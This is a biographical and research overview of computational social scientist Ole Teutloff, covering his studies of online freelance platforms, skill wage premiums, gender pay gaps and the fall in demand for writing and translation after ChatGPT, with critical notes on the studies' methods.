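# Ole Teutloff: career and research on online labor, skills and AI

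## Education, posts and collaborators

Ole Teutloff is a computational social scientist who studies how new technology changes the demand for skills, mostly with data from websites where freelancers find remote work. His best-known study, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), looks at freelance jobs after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It found that demand fell for skills the chatbot could replace, such as writing and translation, and rose for some others, such as machine learning. Nearly all of his research is collaborative, much of it with a small group of economists and data scientists who have ties to the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for research on the internet and society.

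Computational social science uses programming and large digital records to answer questions about society. Teutloff and his co-authors, for example, use an algorithm to sort millions of job postings by the skills required, rather than surveying a few thousand workers about what they do, as a labor economist might. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Ole Teutloff* lists network science, natural language processing (the automatic analysis of text), labor markets and AI governance among his interests. Computational methods give researchers scale and detail, but companies produce these records for their own business reasons, so anyone using them has to know how they were created.

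### Education and posts

Teutloff's first degree was in political science. An older student profile from the Oxford Internet Institute lists the degree without naming the university, and mentions his interest in using data science to improve policy-making. He also holds a Master of Public Policy from the Hertie School, a school of governance in Berlin. His profiles give no year for that degree, but they list it after his Oxford degree, apparently in reverse chronological order, so he probably earned it before the Oxford one.

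Teutloff studied at the Oxford Internet Institute from October 2018 to August 2019 and earned an MSc in Social Data Science. His student profile links him to a project on whether labor market data from the internet can show which new skills matter and which new occupations will last. He has continued to work on closely related questions.

His PhD, also in social data science, is from the University of Copenhagen, where he worked at the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science (SODAS). His profiles do not give the thesis title, the supervisors or the date of the defense. In October 2023 the University of Copenhagen's *Strong AI skills significantly raise salaries* (2023) described him as a PhD student, and the Carlsberg Foundation's award notice *The Inequality Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still listed him as a "PhD fellow". In January 2025 the university's article *AI creates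 new winners and losers in the labour market* (2025) called him an affiliated researcher but his co-author Johanna Einsiedler a PhD student, which weakly suggests that he had finished or nearly finished. In January 2026 Wolfson College's page *Ole Teutloff* listed the doctorate as complete. His profiles do not confirm whether the papers he published in these years made up the thesis.

Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank that featured an article on Teutloff's research, describes him in its profile *Ole Teutloff* as a PhD fellow "at SODAS and the University of Edinburgh". None of the Oxford or Copenhagen pages mentions Edinburgh, and the later profiles credit the degree to Copenhagen alone. He may have spent part of the doctorate in Edinburgh, or Bruegel may have made a mistake, but Copenhagen is the safer attribution for the PhD.

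Teutloff returned to the Oxford Internet Institute in June 2025 as a visiting research fellow, funded by the Carlsberg Foundation, a Danish research funder. He kept a link to SODAS in Copenhagen as a guest researcher. The institute gives no end date for his fellowship. The most recent confirmation of it is from July 2026, when the profile *Ole Teutloff* by the Science of Startups Initiative, a research project at the institute, still listed him in both roles. Wolfson College, Oxford, also lists him as a junior research fellow, without dates, and the most recent confirmation of that post is the college's own page from January 2026.

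His work outside universities is harder to place in time. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, he previously worked at:

- the OECD, the Paris-based organization of mostly rich countries that compares their economic policies
- KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that studies how governments and companies should manage AI

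He has also been a consultant for the World Bank and for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. His profiles give no year, job title or description of the work for either role. The ILO is also a partner in the data project behind much of his research, but his profiles do not connect the consulting to that project.

Teutloff co-founded the DWG Data Science Company (Datenwissenschaftliche Gesellschaft Berlin) and was its chief technology officer in January 2025. The ChatGPT paper lists DWG as an affiliation for both him and Fabian Braesemann, the firm's managing director and another of its founders. The fifth of the paper's six authors, Pamela Mishkin, signed as an independent researcher, with a footnote explaining that she did not write in her official capacity at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Readers should know about these affiliations,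 though neither is a reason to distrust the results.

### Online labor platforms and skill tags

An online labor platform is a website where clients post jobs that freelancers do remotely. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer are the best known. Clients range from private individuals to startups and Fortune 500 companies, and the work includes writing, translation, software, design, marketing and legal services. The platform that Teutloff and his co-authors used for the ChatGPT study asked to remain anonymous. It is based in the United States, but many of its workers live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe.

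Teutloff and colleagues describe how a job gets onto that platform. The client types in a title. From the title, the platform automatically generates a list of skill tags, which are labels such as "copywriting" or "JavaScript", and the client can then edit the list. Some tags are broad ("graphic design") and some are very narrow ("Adobe Photoshop", or translation between Chinese and English). The median job carries six of them. The client also writes a description and can add further details:

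- how long the job should take, in four bands from under three weeks up to a year
- what level of experience the worker should have, from a cheap novice to a veteran who costs more
- the expected budget

The duration and experience level in a job post are not binding, and a novice sometimes gets a job meant for a veteran. These fields therefore show what clients wanted when they posted, which is useful for studying demand but much less useful for studying who got the work.

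The platform suggests the tags, and a client in a hurry may accept them as they are, so the data can reflect the platform's suggestions as much as the client's own view of the job. The platform also changes the available tags over time. When the programming language Python moved from version 2 to version 3, new postings got the updated tag and old postings kept the old one. A simple count of tags would show demand for one skill collapsing and another appearing, even though clients were asking for much the same work. To avoid this, Teutloff and colleagues grouped postings with similar tags into broader skill clusters that stay fixed over the study period.

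Online labor platforms are worth studying mostly because they show changes in demand quickly. An employer who needs less translation will often keep the translator on for a while, and official statistics will take longer still to register the change. A client on a platform doesn't post the next job. The postings are also unusually detailed. A national survey might record that someone is a "software developer", while a posting lists the languages and tools the client wants, and often a price. Teutloff and colleagues call the platform a real-world "lab", a phrase they borrow from the economists John Horton and Prasanna Tambe.

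The comparison is limited because nobody assigns clients or workers at random, and freelancing is a small and unusual part of the economy. Discussing an earlier study with the University of Copenhagen in 2023, Teutloff said that permanent employees often work in teams and hierarchies, where they also need social skills. He thought the technical skills required were more alike, because a machine learning project on a platform need not differ much from one inside a company. That seems reasonable for the content of the work, but it does less to show that demand inside companies will change as demand for freelancers does. A company can retrain employees or give them other tasks, while a freelancer's client has no reason to do either.

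### The Online Labour Index

Much of the data behind this research comes from the Online Labour Index, an Oxford project that has tracked new job postings on online labor platforms since 2016. Otto Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta wrote the original paper describing the index. Its aim was to provide statistics on online freelancing similar to those governments keep on ordinary jobs. National statistics cover this work poorly because the client, freelancer and platform may each be in a different country.

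The index counts the projects and tasks that clients post, broken down by the client's country and by six broad occupational groups. It first covered five English-language platforms: Upwork, Fiverr, Freelancer, PeoplePerHour and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks. In *Online Labour Index 2020*, Stephany, Kässi and colleagues (2021) added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language sites. Adding platforms raises the total even if clients aren't posting more jobs, so the team used chain linking, a standard method in economic statistics that joins the old series to the new one without a jump in level.

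By early 2021 the index stood about 90% higher than in mid-2016. The paper gives this as ten percent a year, but 90% over roughly four and a half years is closer to 15% a year. Software and technology made up 43% of demand. The index dips at Christmas and in summer, and in 2020 it fell sharply in March, hit a record in May and dropped again over the summer as the pandemic went on. Anyone attributing a change in postings to a single event, such as the release of a chatbot, has to separate that change from these swings.

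Stephany and colleagues acknowledge several of the index's gaps. The original index covered only platforms that operated in English, and the new one covers only three languages. Its smallest geographical unit is the country, so it cannot distinguish a capital city from a village. Platforms do not publish how many people regularly work through them, which makes the size of the workforce hard to estimate. The index does not directly record workers' gender, so the team used first names and countries to estimate it for 14,838 profiles on two platforms, and arrived at about 39% women. The index also counts postings, which do not show whether the client hired anyone or what the freelancer earned.

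For the ChatGPT study, Teutloff and colleagues used postings from one platform, which the index had monitored daily since January 2017. Details of individual jobs required extra rounds of collection between November 2021 and August 2023. Software errors also left some gaps in the data, which appear as sudden blips in the number of postings. The collection ran without errors from May 2022 to September 2023, which includes the launch of ChatGPT. However, the study's data start in January 2021, and the earlier months help set the trend used to measure any change. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without the problem periods and, separately, with controls for each week.

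### The main co-authors

Fabian Braesemann probably has more ties to Teutloff than any other collaborator. He is a research lecturer in AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute and holds a doctorate from the Vienna University of Economics and Business. He uses network methods to study startups, housing and labor markets. He also runs DWG and leads the Science of Startups Initiative, which lists Teutloff as a team member. The two have published together since at least 2022.

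Kässi is a labor economist with a background in econometrics who works at ETLA, an economic research institute in Helsinki. He co-wrote both the ChatGPT study and an earlier paper with Teutloff on the geography of remote work. Lehdonvirta, who worked with Kässi on the original index, also co-wrote the remote work paper, and was at the Oxford Internet Institute when the 2020 version of the index came out. Fabian Stephany, another co-author of the remote work paper, is the first author of the paper on the updated index and was a research lecturer at the same institute in 2023. He matters most to Teutloff's research on pay, which examines how much a single skill is worth and how much that depends on the worker's other skills.

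Two more people joined for the ChatGPT study. Einsiedler, the second author, was a PhD student at SODAS when the paper appeared. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, the corresponding author, is an assistant professor in the computer science department at University College London. She also belongs to the external faculty of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna that covered the study in *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* She had already studied how people talked about work during the pandemic using topic modeling, in which an algorithm finds the themes in a large body of text. The ChatGPT study uses a related technique to sort its postings.

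## Studies of remote work and the pay value of skills, 2020 to 2024

Before ChatGPT, most of Teutloff's research dealt with who earns well from online work and why. One exception was the CoRisk-Index, a pandemic project he co-authored. *Quo Vadis, CoRisk-Index?* (Stephany, Braesemann and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an automated tool for measuring the risk companies saw in Covid-19. According to the article *The CoRisk-Index*, it counted mentions of "corona" in US company reports and measured how negative the sentences containing the word were.

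### Who gets remote work

Remote work could in principle bring jobs to poorer countries and rural areas, since clients can hire from anywhere and living costs there are low. *The global polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2022), on which Teutloff was the third of six authors, examined whether it does. The team collected data on 1.8 million jobs from one large online labor platform, covering 2013 to 2020, and matched the workers' locations to statistics on income, education and internet access in 139 countries.

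Freelancers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) did more than half of the work. Average pay was above $30 an hour in the United States, Britain and Russia, and about $6 in Bangladesh and the Philippines. In 2020 almost every country in Europe and North America had at least ten projects per million people, but only 15% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa did. Kenya, however, was about as active per person as the United States, and South African freelancers earned about as much as European ones.

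Among OECD members and six large emerging economies, the capital region had on average more than three times as many jobs per person as other regions, and its freelancers earned 24% more per hour. In the Global South, it had more than 15 times as many jobs per person, and the pay gap was 53%. The paper treats this as a divide between cities and rural areas, which is a rough reading because the "other regions" include large cities as well as villages.

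Pay varied more between occupations than between countries. Groups of occupations that relied on computing skills averaged $16 to $17 an hour, those that relied on language and writing $15 to $16, and those that relied on clerical work or spoken communication $6 to $9. The best-paid occupation was paralegal work, which requires knowledge of the client's legal system but not an exceptionally long education. Voice announcers also earned well, apparently because a US accent is hard to copy. Occupations with more applicants per job paid less. In non-technical work, clients put more weight on a freelancer's past projects, so newcomers may have to undercut others to get a first job.

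Low living costs explained only a small part of where the work went. Education, internet connections and a local technology industry mattered more. Braesemann and colleagues therefore warned that programs to bring remote jobs to Africa, such as Kenya's Ajira Digital, could push pay down if they trained many more people for the same crowded occupations. They recommended training in scarce skills alongside investment in the local economy. The warning is plausible, but the study compares regions rather than testing a training program. Young, skilled people also move to capitals for other reasons, which the authors think probably explains part of the gap.

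To compare so many jobs, the team had to assign each one to an occupation and ignore the mix of skills within it. Teutloff's next major study, with Fabian Stephany, examined that mix.

### Estimating the price of a skill

In *What is the price of a skill?* (*Research Policy*, 2024), Stephany and Teutloff estimated how much 962 skills were worth to about 25,000 freelancers in the United States. Their 2022 working paper of the same title, co-written with Vili Lehdonvirta, lists Stephany and Teutloff as equal contributors. It used 49,884 projects posted between 2014 and 2021 and left out workers outside the United States, whose wages partly reflect local prices.

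The first step was to build a network of skill tags, with a link between two skills when a worker uses both in the same project. A project that needs Python, data analysis and TensorFlow (software for building neural networks) therefore creates three links, one for each pair. Links become stronger as more projects combine the same two skills. An algorithm then divided the network into seven groups of closely linked skills: finance and legal, software and technology, marketing, design, audio and video, writing, and administration. The links sometimes cut across the usual categories. Creative writing, for instance, was close to the design skills and far from French translation.

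The second step was to put a price on each skill that appeared in at least 20 projects. The simplest way is to compare average hourly wages:

wage ratio = (average wage of projects with the skill ÷ average wage of projects without it) − 1

By this measure, deep learning projects paid 114% more than other projects. But the other projects include data entry, and the people who do deep learning may have more experience. The authors therefore also ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor goes with another while holding others fixed. In outline, for each skill:

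ln(hourly wage) = α + β × skill + γ × controls + error

Here "skill" is 1 if the project uses the skill and 0 if it does not. The controls cover the worker's experience and location, the year and the occupation. The coefficient β is the skill premium. For deep learning it was 0.27, or roughly 27%, less than a quarter of the simple wage ratio. (Because the equation uses logarithms, the exact increase is e^β − 1, or 31%. The difference is small for most skills.)

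The third step was to explain why some skills pay more than others. This regression has one observation per skill:

premium = b₀ + b₁ × supply + b₂ × demand + b₃ × skill group + b₄ × skill complementarity + error

Supply is the number of workers who have the skill, and demand is the number of projects that ask for it. As one would expect, skills were worth more when demand was high and supply low. The less obvious part is skill complementarity, the degree to which a skill gains value by being combined with others. In the 2022 version, Stephany and colleagues measured it with a variant of PageRank, a method for scoring points in a network by their connections:

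PR(i) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ [PR(j) × v(j) ÷ c(j)]

The sum runs over every skill *j* linked to skill *i*. The number of skills is *n*, *c(j)* is the number of links that skill *j* has, *v(j)* is its market value, and *d* is a constant that sets how much the links count. A skill scores highly if the skills linked to it score highly and pay well. Adding this score to the model raised the share of variation in skill values it explained from 37% to 67%.

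That improvement probably overstates the importance of skill complementarity. Suppose a project pays $100 an hour and uses both Python and TensorFlow. Its wage raises the estimated value of both skills, so each skill's value will seem to predict the other's even if combining them adds nothing. A later version of the paper corrected for this by removing the influence of shared projects from the measured value of a skill's closest neighbors, and the neighbors' values then explained less.

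The later version also replaced the single score with three measures: the number of other skills that a skill combines with, the variety of those skills, and how well they pay. Higher values on all three went with a higher premium. The authors describe the measures in *Skills to ‘race with the machines’* (2024), a plain-language article for HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

### Why the same skill pays some workers more

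A skill's premium can vary widely between workers. To measure these differences, the authors assigned each freelancer to whichever of the seven groups contained most of that person's skills, then estimated each skill's premium separately for each group of freelancers. Software and technology skills were worth about seven times as much to marketing freelancers as to software freelancers, and about ten times as much to those in finance and law.

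If a freelance software developer and a freelance accountant each earn $50 an hour, and learning a programming language goes with 2% higher pay for the developer, the developer's premium is $1 an hour. At ten times that premium, the accountant's would be 20%, or $10 an hour. The 2% is invented for this example, but the multiple of ten is the study's average for this kind of skill. A likely reason for the gap is that most developers can already program, so one more language does little to set them apart, whereas few accountants can program at all. The multiples look large partly because the starting premium may be very small.

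This result also changed between versions. In 2022, Stephany and colleagues reported that most skills had their highest value when combined with skills of the same type, but the published article reports the opposite. The earlier version relied mainly on the simple wage ratio, and the published article's move to premiums with controls may explain the reversal. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about this finding in particular.

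### The 21% premium for AI skills

The authors then looked at AI skills, meaning skills for building AI systems or doing the programming and data work behind them. They labeled 42 skill tags by hand, though only about half appeared often enough to analyze. The list runs from machine learning to general tools such as Java and cloud computing, and doesn't cover skill at using chatbots. Nearly all of the data come from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the results describe the earlier market for technical AI skills.

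On average, AI skills went with 21% higher pay, compared with 8% for all skills in the study. For a freelancer on $25 an hour, about the median in the sample, 21% is an extra $5.25, which makes $30.25. The average skill would bring the same wage to $27. The AI average covers a wide range:

| Skill | Wage ratio, no controls | Skill premium, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 101% | 40% |
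| TensorFlow | 107% | 38% |
| Deep learning | 114% | 27% |
| Natural language processing | 102% | 19% |
| Data science | 66% | 17% |
| Data analysis | 40% | 14% |
| Python | 49% | 8% |
| C++ | 4% | 7% |
| Java | 29% | 5% |

Python, probably the first skill many people would learn to work on AI, was worth no more than the average skill. More specialized skills had the high premiums, which the authors attribute to strong demand relative to supply, and to the number, variety and value of the skills that AI skills combine with. Python and Java had about the same premium in 2015–2018, but by 2019–2022 Python's had risen and Java's had fallen, in line with changes in demand.

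These results don't show that a freelancer who learns machine learning will earn 40% more. People who already have strong mathematical training, or who are good at finding well-paying clients, may be more likely to learn it and might earn more anyway. The controls for experience and occupation account for only some of these differences. Following the same people before and after they learn a skill would give a better estimate of its effect, but more than half of the workers in the data had completed two projects or fewer.

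The authors acknowledge that their paper has "no real identification strategy", meaning no way to separate the effect of a skill from other differences between workers. They say it would be wrong to conclude that learning deep learning will raise one's wage by 27%, but reasonable to conclude that it might be a more valuable skill to learn than data analytics. Even that ranking could be wrong if the two skills attract different kinds of people.

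They were less careful when summarizing the result. The evidence shows only that AI skills were associated with 21% higher pay, but the abstract of the published article describes them as increasing wages by 21%. *The Value of AI Skills* (Stephany, 2023) and a post by Stephany and Teutloff on the London School of Economics' business blog make the same causal claim.

The authors also compared each skill's value with an existing measure of its exposure to AI. More valuable skills tended to be slightly more exposed, and most AI skills were both valuable and highly exposed. But the measure shows only that AI is relevant to a skill, not whether AI will replace the skill or make it more useful. The authors thought most AI skills were likely to benefit, at least for now.

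### The training advice

The main recommendation is to tailor training to what each person can already do. Workers would enter their current skills into a tool, which would find their place in the network and suggest useful skills to add. HIIG adds that training should ideally happen inside companies, and that workers need "micro-credentials", which are certificates for short courses or single skills. The paper also suggests that training organizations use online data to track which skills are gaining or losing value, because official lists of skills go out of date.

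Tailored advice makes sense if the same course is worth much more to an accountant than to a developer. But the study measures only how much skills pay, not how much training they require. The authors want to help workers move into related occupations with as little retraining as possible, although their results suggest that skills from a different field often pay more. Those skills probably take longer to learn, so a good recommendation would have to weigh the higher pay against the extra training. The study also found that skills are worth less when more workers have them, so if thousands of people take a recommended course, the skill's 2019 premium will be a poor guide to what it pays afterward.

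### The gender wage gap among freelancers

Teutloff also used skill tags to study why women earn less than men on an online labor platform. The current version of this working paper is *Skills, Job Application Strategies, and the Gender Wage Gap* (2025), written with Stenzhorn and Kässi. The three authors contributed equally and are listed in reverse alphabetical order. They studied 45,107 hourly paid projects by 23,425 US freelancers between 2015 and 2021, and inferred gender from first names. When they checked 300 of these guesses against profile pictures, about 97% matched.

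Men earned $42 an hour on average and women $31. The paper reports the gap as 33.6 log points, which means women earned about 29% less than men. One might have expected a smaller gap, since freelancers have flexible hours and work from home.

To estimate what each freelancer's skills were worth, the authors trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict a project's wage from its skill tags. They then applied it to the skills on each freelancer's profile. With controls for these skill values, education and a few other factors, the gap shrank to 12.6 log points. The authors also examined how freelancers applied for work in the 27,698 projects with enough application data. Women applied for fewer projects that called for an expert, and for projects whose skills usually paid less. They also advertised lower hourly rates, averaging $49 compared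 with $70 for men. Once the authors controlled for all this, the gap was 1.8 log points.

The authors conclude that application behavior accounts for up to 90% of the gap, with advertised rates alone making up about half of what the model explains. But a freelancer's advertised rate already reflects their skills, so when a model includes both, some of the value of skills will appear as an effect of the rate. The authors also collected these rates in 2020 and 2022, after many of the projects had taken place. Some freelancers may therefore have advertised higher rates because they had already been paid well, although 56% of rates did not change between the two collections.

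ZEW, the research institute where Eliza Stenzhorn works, announced in *Why Women Earn Less in the Gig Economy* that the study found no evidence of gender-based discrimination. The paper is more cautious, because women who expect clients to pay them less may ask for less or avoid certain jobs, and the model would count that as a difference in application behavior. But women won a slightly larger share of the jobs they applied for, 38% compared with 36% for men, and their projects were longer on average, so some may have given up higher pay for steadier work. The researchers could not see whether freelancers had children or other jobs, so they could not establish why men and women applied differently.

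## The study of freelance demand after ChatGPT

Nearly all the data in Stephany and Teutloff's study of skill prices came from before ChatGPT. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, published online in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in January 2025, Teutloff and colleagues examined how ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 changed what clients asked freelancers to do. Earlier studies had mostly compared a few broad kinds of work, but they divided the market into much narrower categories, which let them look for gains as well as losses in demand.

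### Grouping the postings

The team sorted more than 3 million postings from the unnamed platform by their skill tags, ignoring titles and descriptions. A language model converted each posting's tags into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Renamed tags, such as "news writing style" and "news writing", therefore ended up close together. The team then compressed these lists and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of at least 1,000 postings, which yielded 286 skill clusters.

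Each cluster then needed a label for its exposure to AI. The authors defined three:

- **Substitutable by AI:** a non-expert with a language model can do the work about as well as an expert.
- **Complementary to AI:** a non-expert with a language model would do the work noticeably worse, but an expert can use one to finish in half the time or less.
- **Unaffected:** a language model gives only limited help, and does not halve an expert's time.

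"Unaffected" is a slightly misleading name, since work that ChatGPT made 40% faster would still fall into that group.

Two of the authors labeled every cluster independently, then agreed on 55 labels they were confident about. They used these to refine their instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o until it matched 93% of them. GPT-4o then labeled all 286 clusters. The authors reviewed its reasoning, changed labels where they found the reasoning unconvincing, and merged small clusters that appeared or vanished when the platform renamed a skill. That left 116 clusters, of which 12 were substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected. The substitutable clusters are mostly writing and translation. Much of the complementary work is programming, and much of the unaffected work is visual, such as illustration.

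The 93% probably overstates GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set. The 55 clusters were the ones people found easiest to label, and the team tested its instructions on the same clusters it had used to improve them.

### Difference-in-differences

Demand on the platform was growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison of writing jobs would mix the effect of ChatGPT with everything else that changed. Difference-in-differences is a standard way around this. It takes the change in the group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it did not. In outline, the authors estimated:

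ln(postings) = β₀ + β₁ × complementary + β₂ × substitutable + γ × after + δ₁ × (complementary × after) + δ₂ × (substitutable × after) + error

Each observation is the number of new postings in one cluster in one week. "Complementary" and "substitutable" are 1 for clusters with that label and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 from the week of ChatGPT's launch. The coefficient γ measures the change in demand in unaffected clusters, and δ₁ and δ₂ measure how much the change in the other two groups differed from it.

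δ₂ measures the effect of ChatGPT only if the substitutable and unaffected clusters would have kept moving in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can test this parallel-trends assumption directly, but Teutloff and his co-authors found that the groups had moved together before the launch, apart from one odd week in early 2022. They found no effect when they dropped the data from after the launch and pretended that ChatGPT had come out in May 2022. They also shuffled the labels among the clusters many times to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as theirs, which is a useful check when there are only 12 substitutable clusters. This gave similar levels of statistical significance.

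The regression has 11,960 observations, or about 103 weeks per cluster. That matches the period in the paper's charts, September 2021 to August 2023, so the main estimates apparently leave out the earliest postings the team collected. The regression weights every cluster equally, whatever its size, so its results describe the average cluster. The total number of writing and translation jobs could have changed by a different amount.

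### The fall in substitutable work

For substitutable work, δ₂ was −0.28, with a standard error of 0.09. This is a fall of 24% relative to unaffected work (e^−0.28 − 1), with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%. Controls for project length, worker experience, the week and the cluster barely changed the estimate.

The paper also reports that substitutable postings fell by 7% in absolute terms, but this appears to be an arithmetic mistake. Unaffected postings rose by 17% (γ was 0.16), and the authors added +17% to −24%. The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be added. If a substitutable cluster had 100 postings a week before the launch, it would have had 117 after growing at the same rate as the unaffected clusters. A level 24% below that is 89, so the absolute fall is about 11%.

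The authors then split the postings by how long the client expected the job to take. They concluded that work in substitutable clusters had shifted from short gigs to longer projects. The coefficients, in log points, give little support for that:

| Expected length | Change in unaffected clusters | Substitutable relative to unaffected | Implied absolute change in substitutable clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
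| Up to 3 weeks | +0.11 | −0.29 | −0.18 (−16%) |
| 3–9 weeks | +0.14 | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.00 (0%) |
| 9–18 weeks | +0.19 | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.07 (+7%) |
| 18–52 weeks | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 (0%) |

All three estimates for longer projects suggest that they grew more slowly in substitutable clusters than in unaffected ones. They should have grown faster if clients had replaced short jobs with longer ones. Longer projects became a larger share of the remaining jobs because short jobs disappeared. Even the difference between short and longer jobs is uncertain, because the estimates for the two shortest bands differ by 0.15 and each has a standard error of about 0.1.

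### Complementary work and novices

Demand for complementary work as a whole did not change significantly (−0.05, standard error 0.05). But among postings that asked for a novice, the estimate was −0.16, or about 15% less demand than in unaffected clusters.

The abstract calls this a decline in demand for novices, but it is a decline only relative to unaffected clusters. Novice postings in those clusters grew by about 34% after the launch. The two coefficients combined (0.29 − 0.16) imply that novice postings in complementary clusters also grew, by about 14%. Novice postings made up only 8% of postings in complementary clusters.

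The relative fall is still interesting because experiments had found that AI tools help inexperienced workers the most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' own junior staff can now do more with AI, so companies have less need to hire novice freelancers. That is plausible, but they had no data on what happened inside the companies.

### Winners and losers by skill cluster

The effect varied widely between clusters. Relative to unaffected work, demand fell by 59% for writing "about us" pages, 52% for real estate writing, 23% for translation between Western European languages and 20% for blog content, the largest of the affected clusters. Demand for work in less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew held up better. Language models were weaker in those languages, which supports the view that ChatGPT caused the decline. Demand for fiction writing and editing also showed no significant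 fall.

Demand for AI chatbot development rose to 179% above its expected level. Demand for machine learning also grew, by 24% according to the paper's abstract and introduction but by 29% according to its results section. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Teutloff and his coauthors urge caution about individual clusters. Some were already growing or shrinking before the launch, and with 71 estimates, three or four would look significant by chance even if ChatGPT had no effect. They recommend focusing mainly on the extremes.

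The growth in chatbot work is also weak evidence that AI helps the experts who use it. The study labeled a cluster complementary if a language model could speed up the work, but clients probably wanted more chatbots because ChatGPT had made chatbots much better. Web developers get the same speed-up, yet clusters built around JavaScript, HTML and CSS were among the programming clusters that lost the most demand.

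### Budgets and applicants

The authors used budgets and applications to argue against the possibility that postings fell because of a change among freelancers rather than clients. If good translators had left the platform, for instance, some clients might have stopped posting there.

Applicants per posting rose by 0.20 log points, or 22%, in substitutable clusters relative to unaffected ones. For example, a cluster that would otherwise have had 100 postings with 20 applicants each, close to the platform's typical number, would have had about 76 postings with 24 applicants each. Total applications would have gone from 2,000 to about 1,850, a difference well within the margin of error. About as many people were competing for fewer jobs, as one would expect if clients had cut back.

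The estimated change in average budgets for substitutable work is −0.13, a fall of about 12%, with a standard error of 0.07. This just misses the usual threshold for significance, which does not establish the authors' claim that average budgets did not change. A real fall would fit their argument, since prices tend to drop when demand does, but it would also mean that freelancers who still found work were paid less for it.

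### Limitations and the authors' replies

The study has no data on what freelancers earned. The authors reply that freelancers on these platforms have little bargaining power and mostly accept the going rate. If competition did push pay down, cheaper labor would have kept some clients hiring, so the fall in postings would understate the loss of demand. They also cite *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) as finding no drop in the value of projects. In the latest version of that paper, however, Liu and colleagues report that the total value of transactions fell by more than the number of postings, which could mean lower pay, fewer completed hires, or both.

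Image generators such as Midjourney spread during the same period and may have reduced demand for graphic design, which is in the control group. The authors repeated the analysis without the graphic design clusters and got nearly the same result. Any remaining bias of this kind would make the fall in demand for writing and translation look smaller than it was.

The labels are harder to defend because Teutloff and his co-authors made them in 2024 to reflect what ChatGPT could do in November 2022. By 2024 it was common knowledge that writers and translators were losing work, which could have influenced both the researchers' labels and GPT-4o's. They say they considered only the capabilities available at launch, tested GPT-4o against their own labels and checked its reasoning by hand. Hindsight probably made little difference for blog posts and common translations. It matters more for borderline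 clusters, and with only 12 substitutable clusters, relabeling two or three could change the average.

All the data come from one platform, which might have changed its prices or marketing after the launch. The authors could not rule this out, but they found that traffic to the site stayed roughly constant. They expect ordinary labor markets to follow a similar path, but more slowly because of contracts and severance laws, though they did not test this. The data end in September 2023, less than a year after the launch. The authors call their evidence "early" and leave the long-term effects to future research.

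OpenAI, Pamela Mishkin's employer, gave the team access to the interface they used to run GPT-4o. The paper states that its funders had no role in the design or analysis.

### Other studies of freelance platforms

Several other teams studied the same event with broadly the same method. In *Who is AI replacing?* (*Management Science*, 2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for automation-prone writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months. Liu and colleagues report a 22.1% fall in postings for exposed work, or about 20% if one converts their coefficient as Teutloff's team did. They also found about 15% more bids per job, close to the rise in applicants in Teutloff's study. The agreement is reassuring, but the results are not fully independent because the teams studied the same months on large platforms that may overlap.

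Findings differ most on programming. Demirci and her co-authors grouped coding with writing as work in decline. Liu and colleagues found that demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, while freelancers from other fields used ChatGPT to move into it, increasing competition. But Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found that web developers took on 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more, while translators took on 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. The study followed individual freelancers, using construction designers as the comparison group.

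The earnings figures look too large to take literally. In about 80% of the monthly records for web developers, the freelancer had taken no web development job, and a logarithmic measure of earnings changes sharply when someone goes from earning nothing to earning something. Part of the disagreement may also come from what each team counted. If newcomers lose out, established web developers can win more jobs while total postings fall.

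Qiao and colleagues also offer a theory of why AI helps some freelancers and hurts others. In their model, AI makes freelancers faster but also lets clients do without them. Up to an "inflection point", each improvement in AI helps freelancers on balance, and after it each improvement hurts them. They compared the effects of ChatGPT's first version and of GPT-4 in 13 markets. As the theory predicts, some markets went from gains to losses, but none went from losses to gains. If the theory is right, Teutloff's complementary label may stop applying to some work, because later models may be able to do alone what a 2022 chatbot only sped up.

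Experience seems to have offered freelancers little protection. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that, in a study of Upwork by Xiang Hui and two co-authors, the freelancers with the strongest track records suffered the largest setbacks. Teutloff's results are compatible with this, because demand for experienced freelancers in substitutable clusters fell at least as much as demand for novices.

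### Platform data from 2025 and 2026

Demand for freelance writing kept falling after Teutloff's data end. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared Upwork postings with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, and they present their results as descriptive.

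They also sorted 63 categories of work by how common each was in ChatGPT use compared with its earlier share of Upwork postings. In 43 of them, the pattern fit simple substitution, meaning that categories relatively more common in ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork, while relatively less common ones gained share. Results within programming again varied. Between early 2025 and early 2026, web development lost more share than any other category, and mobile development gained the most.

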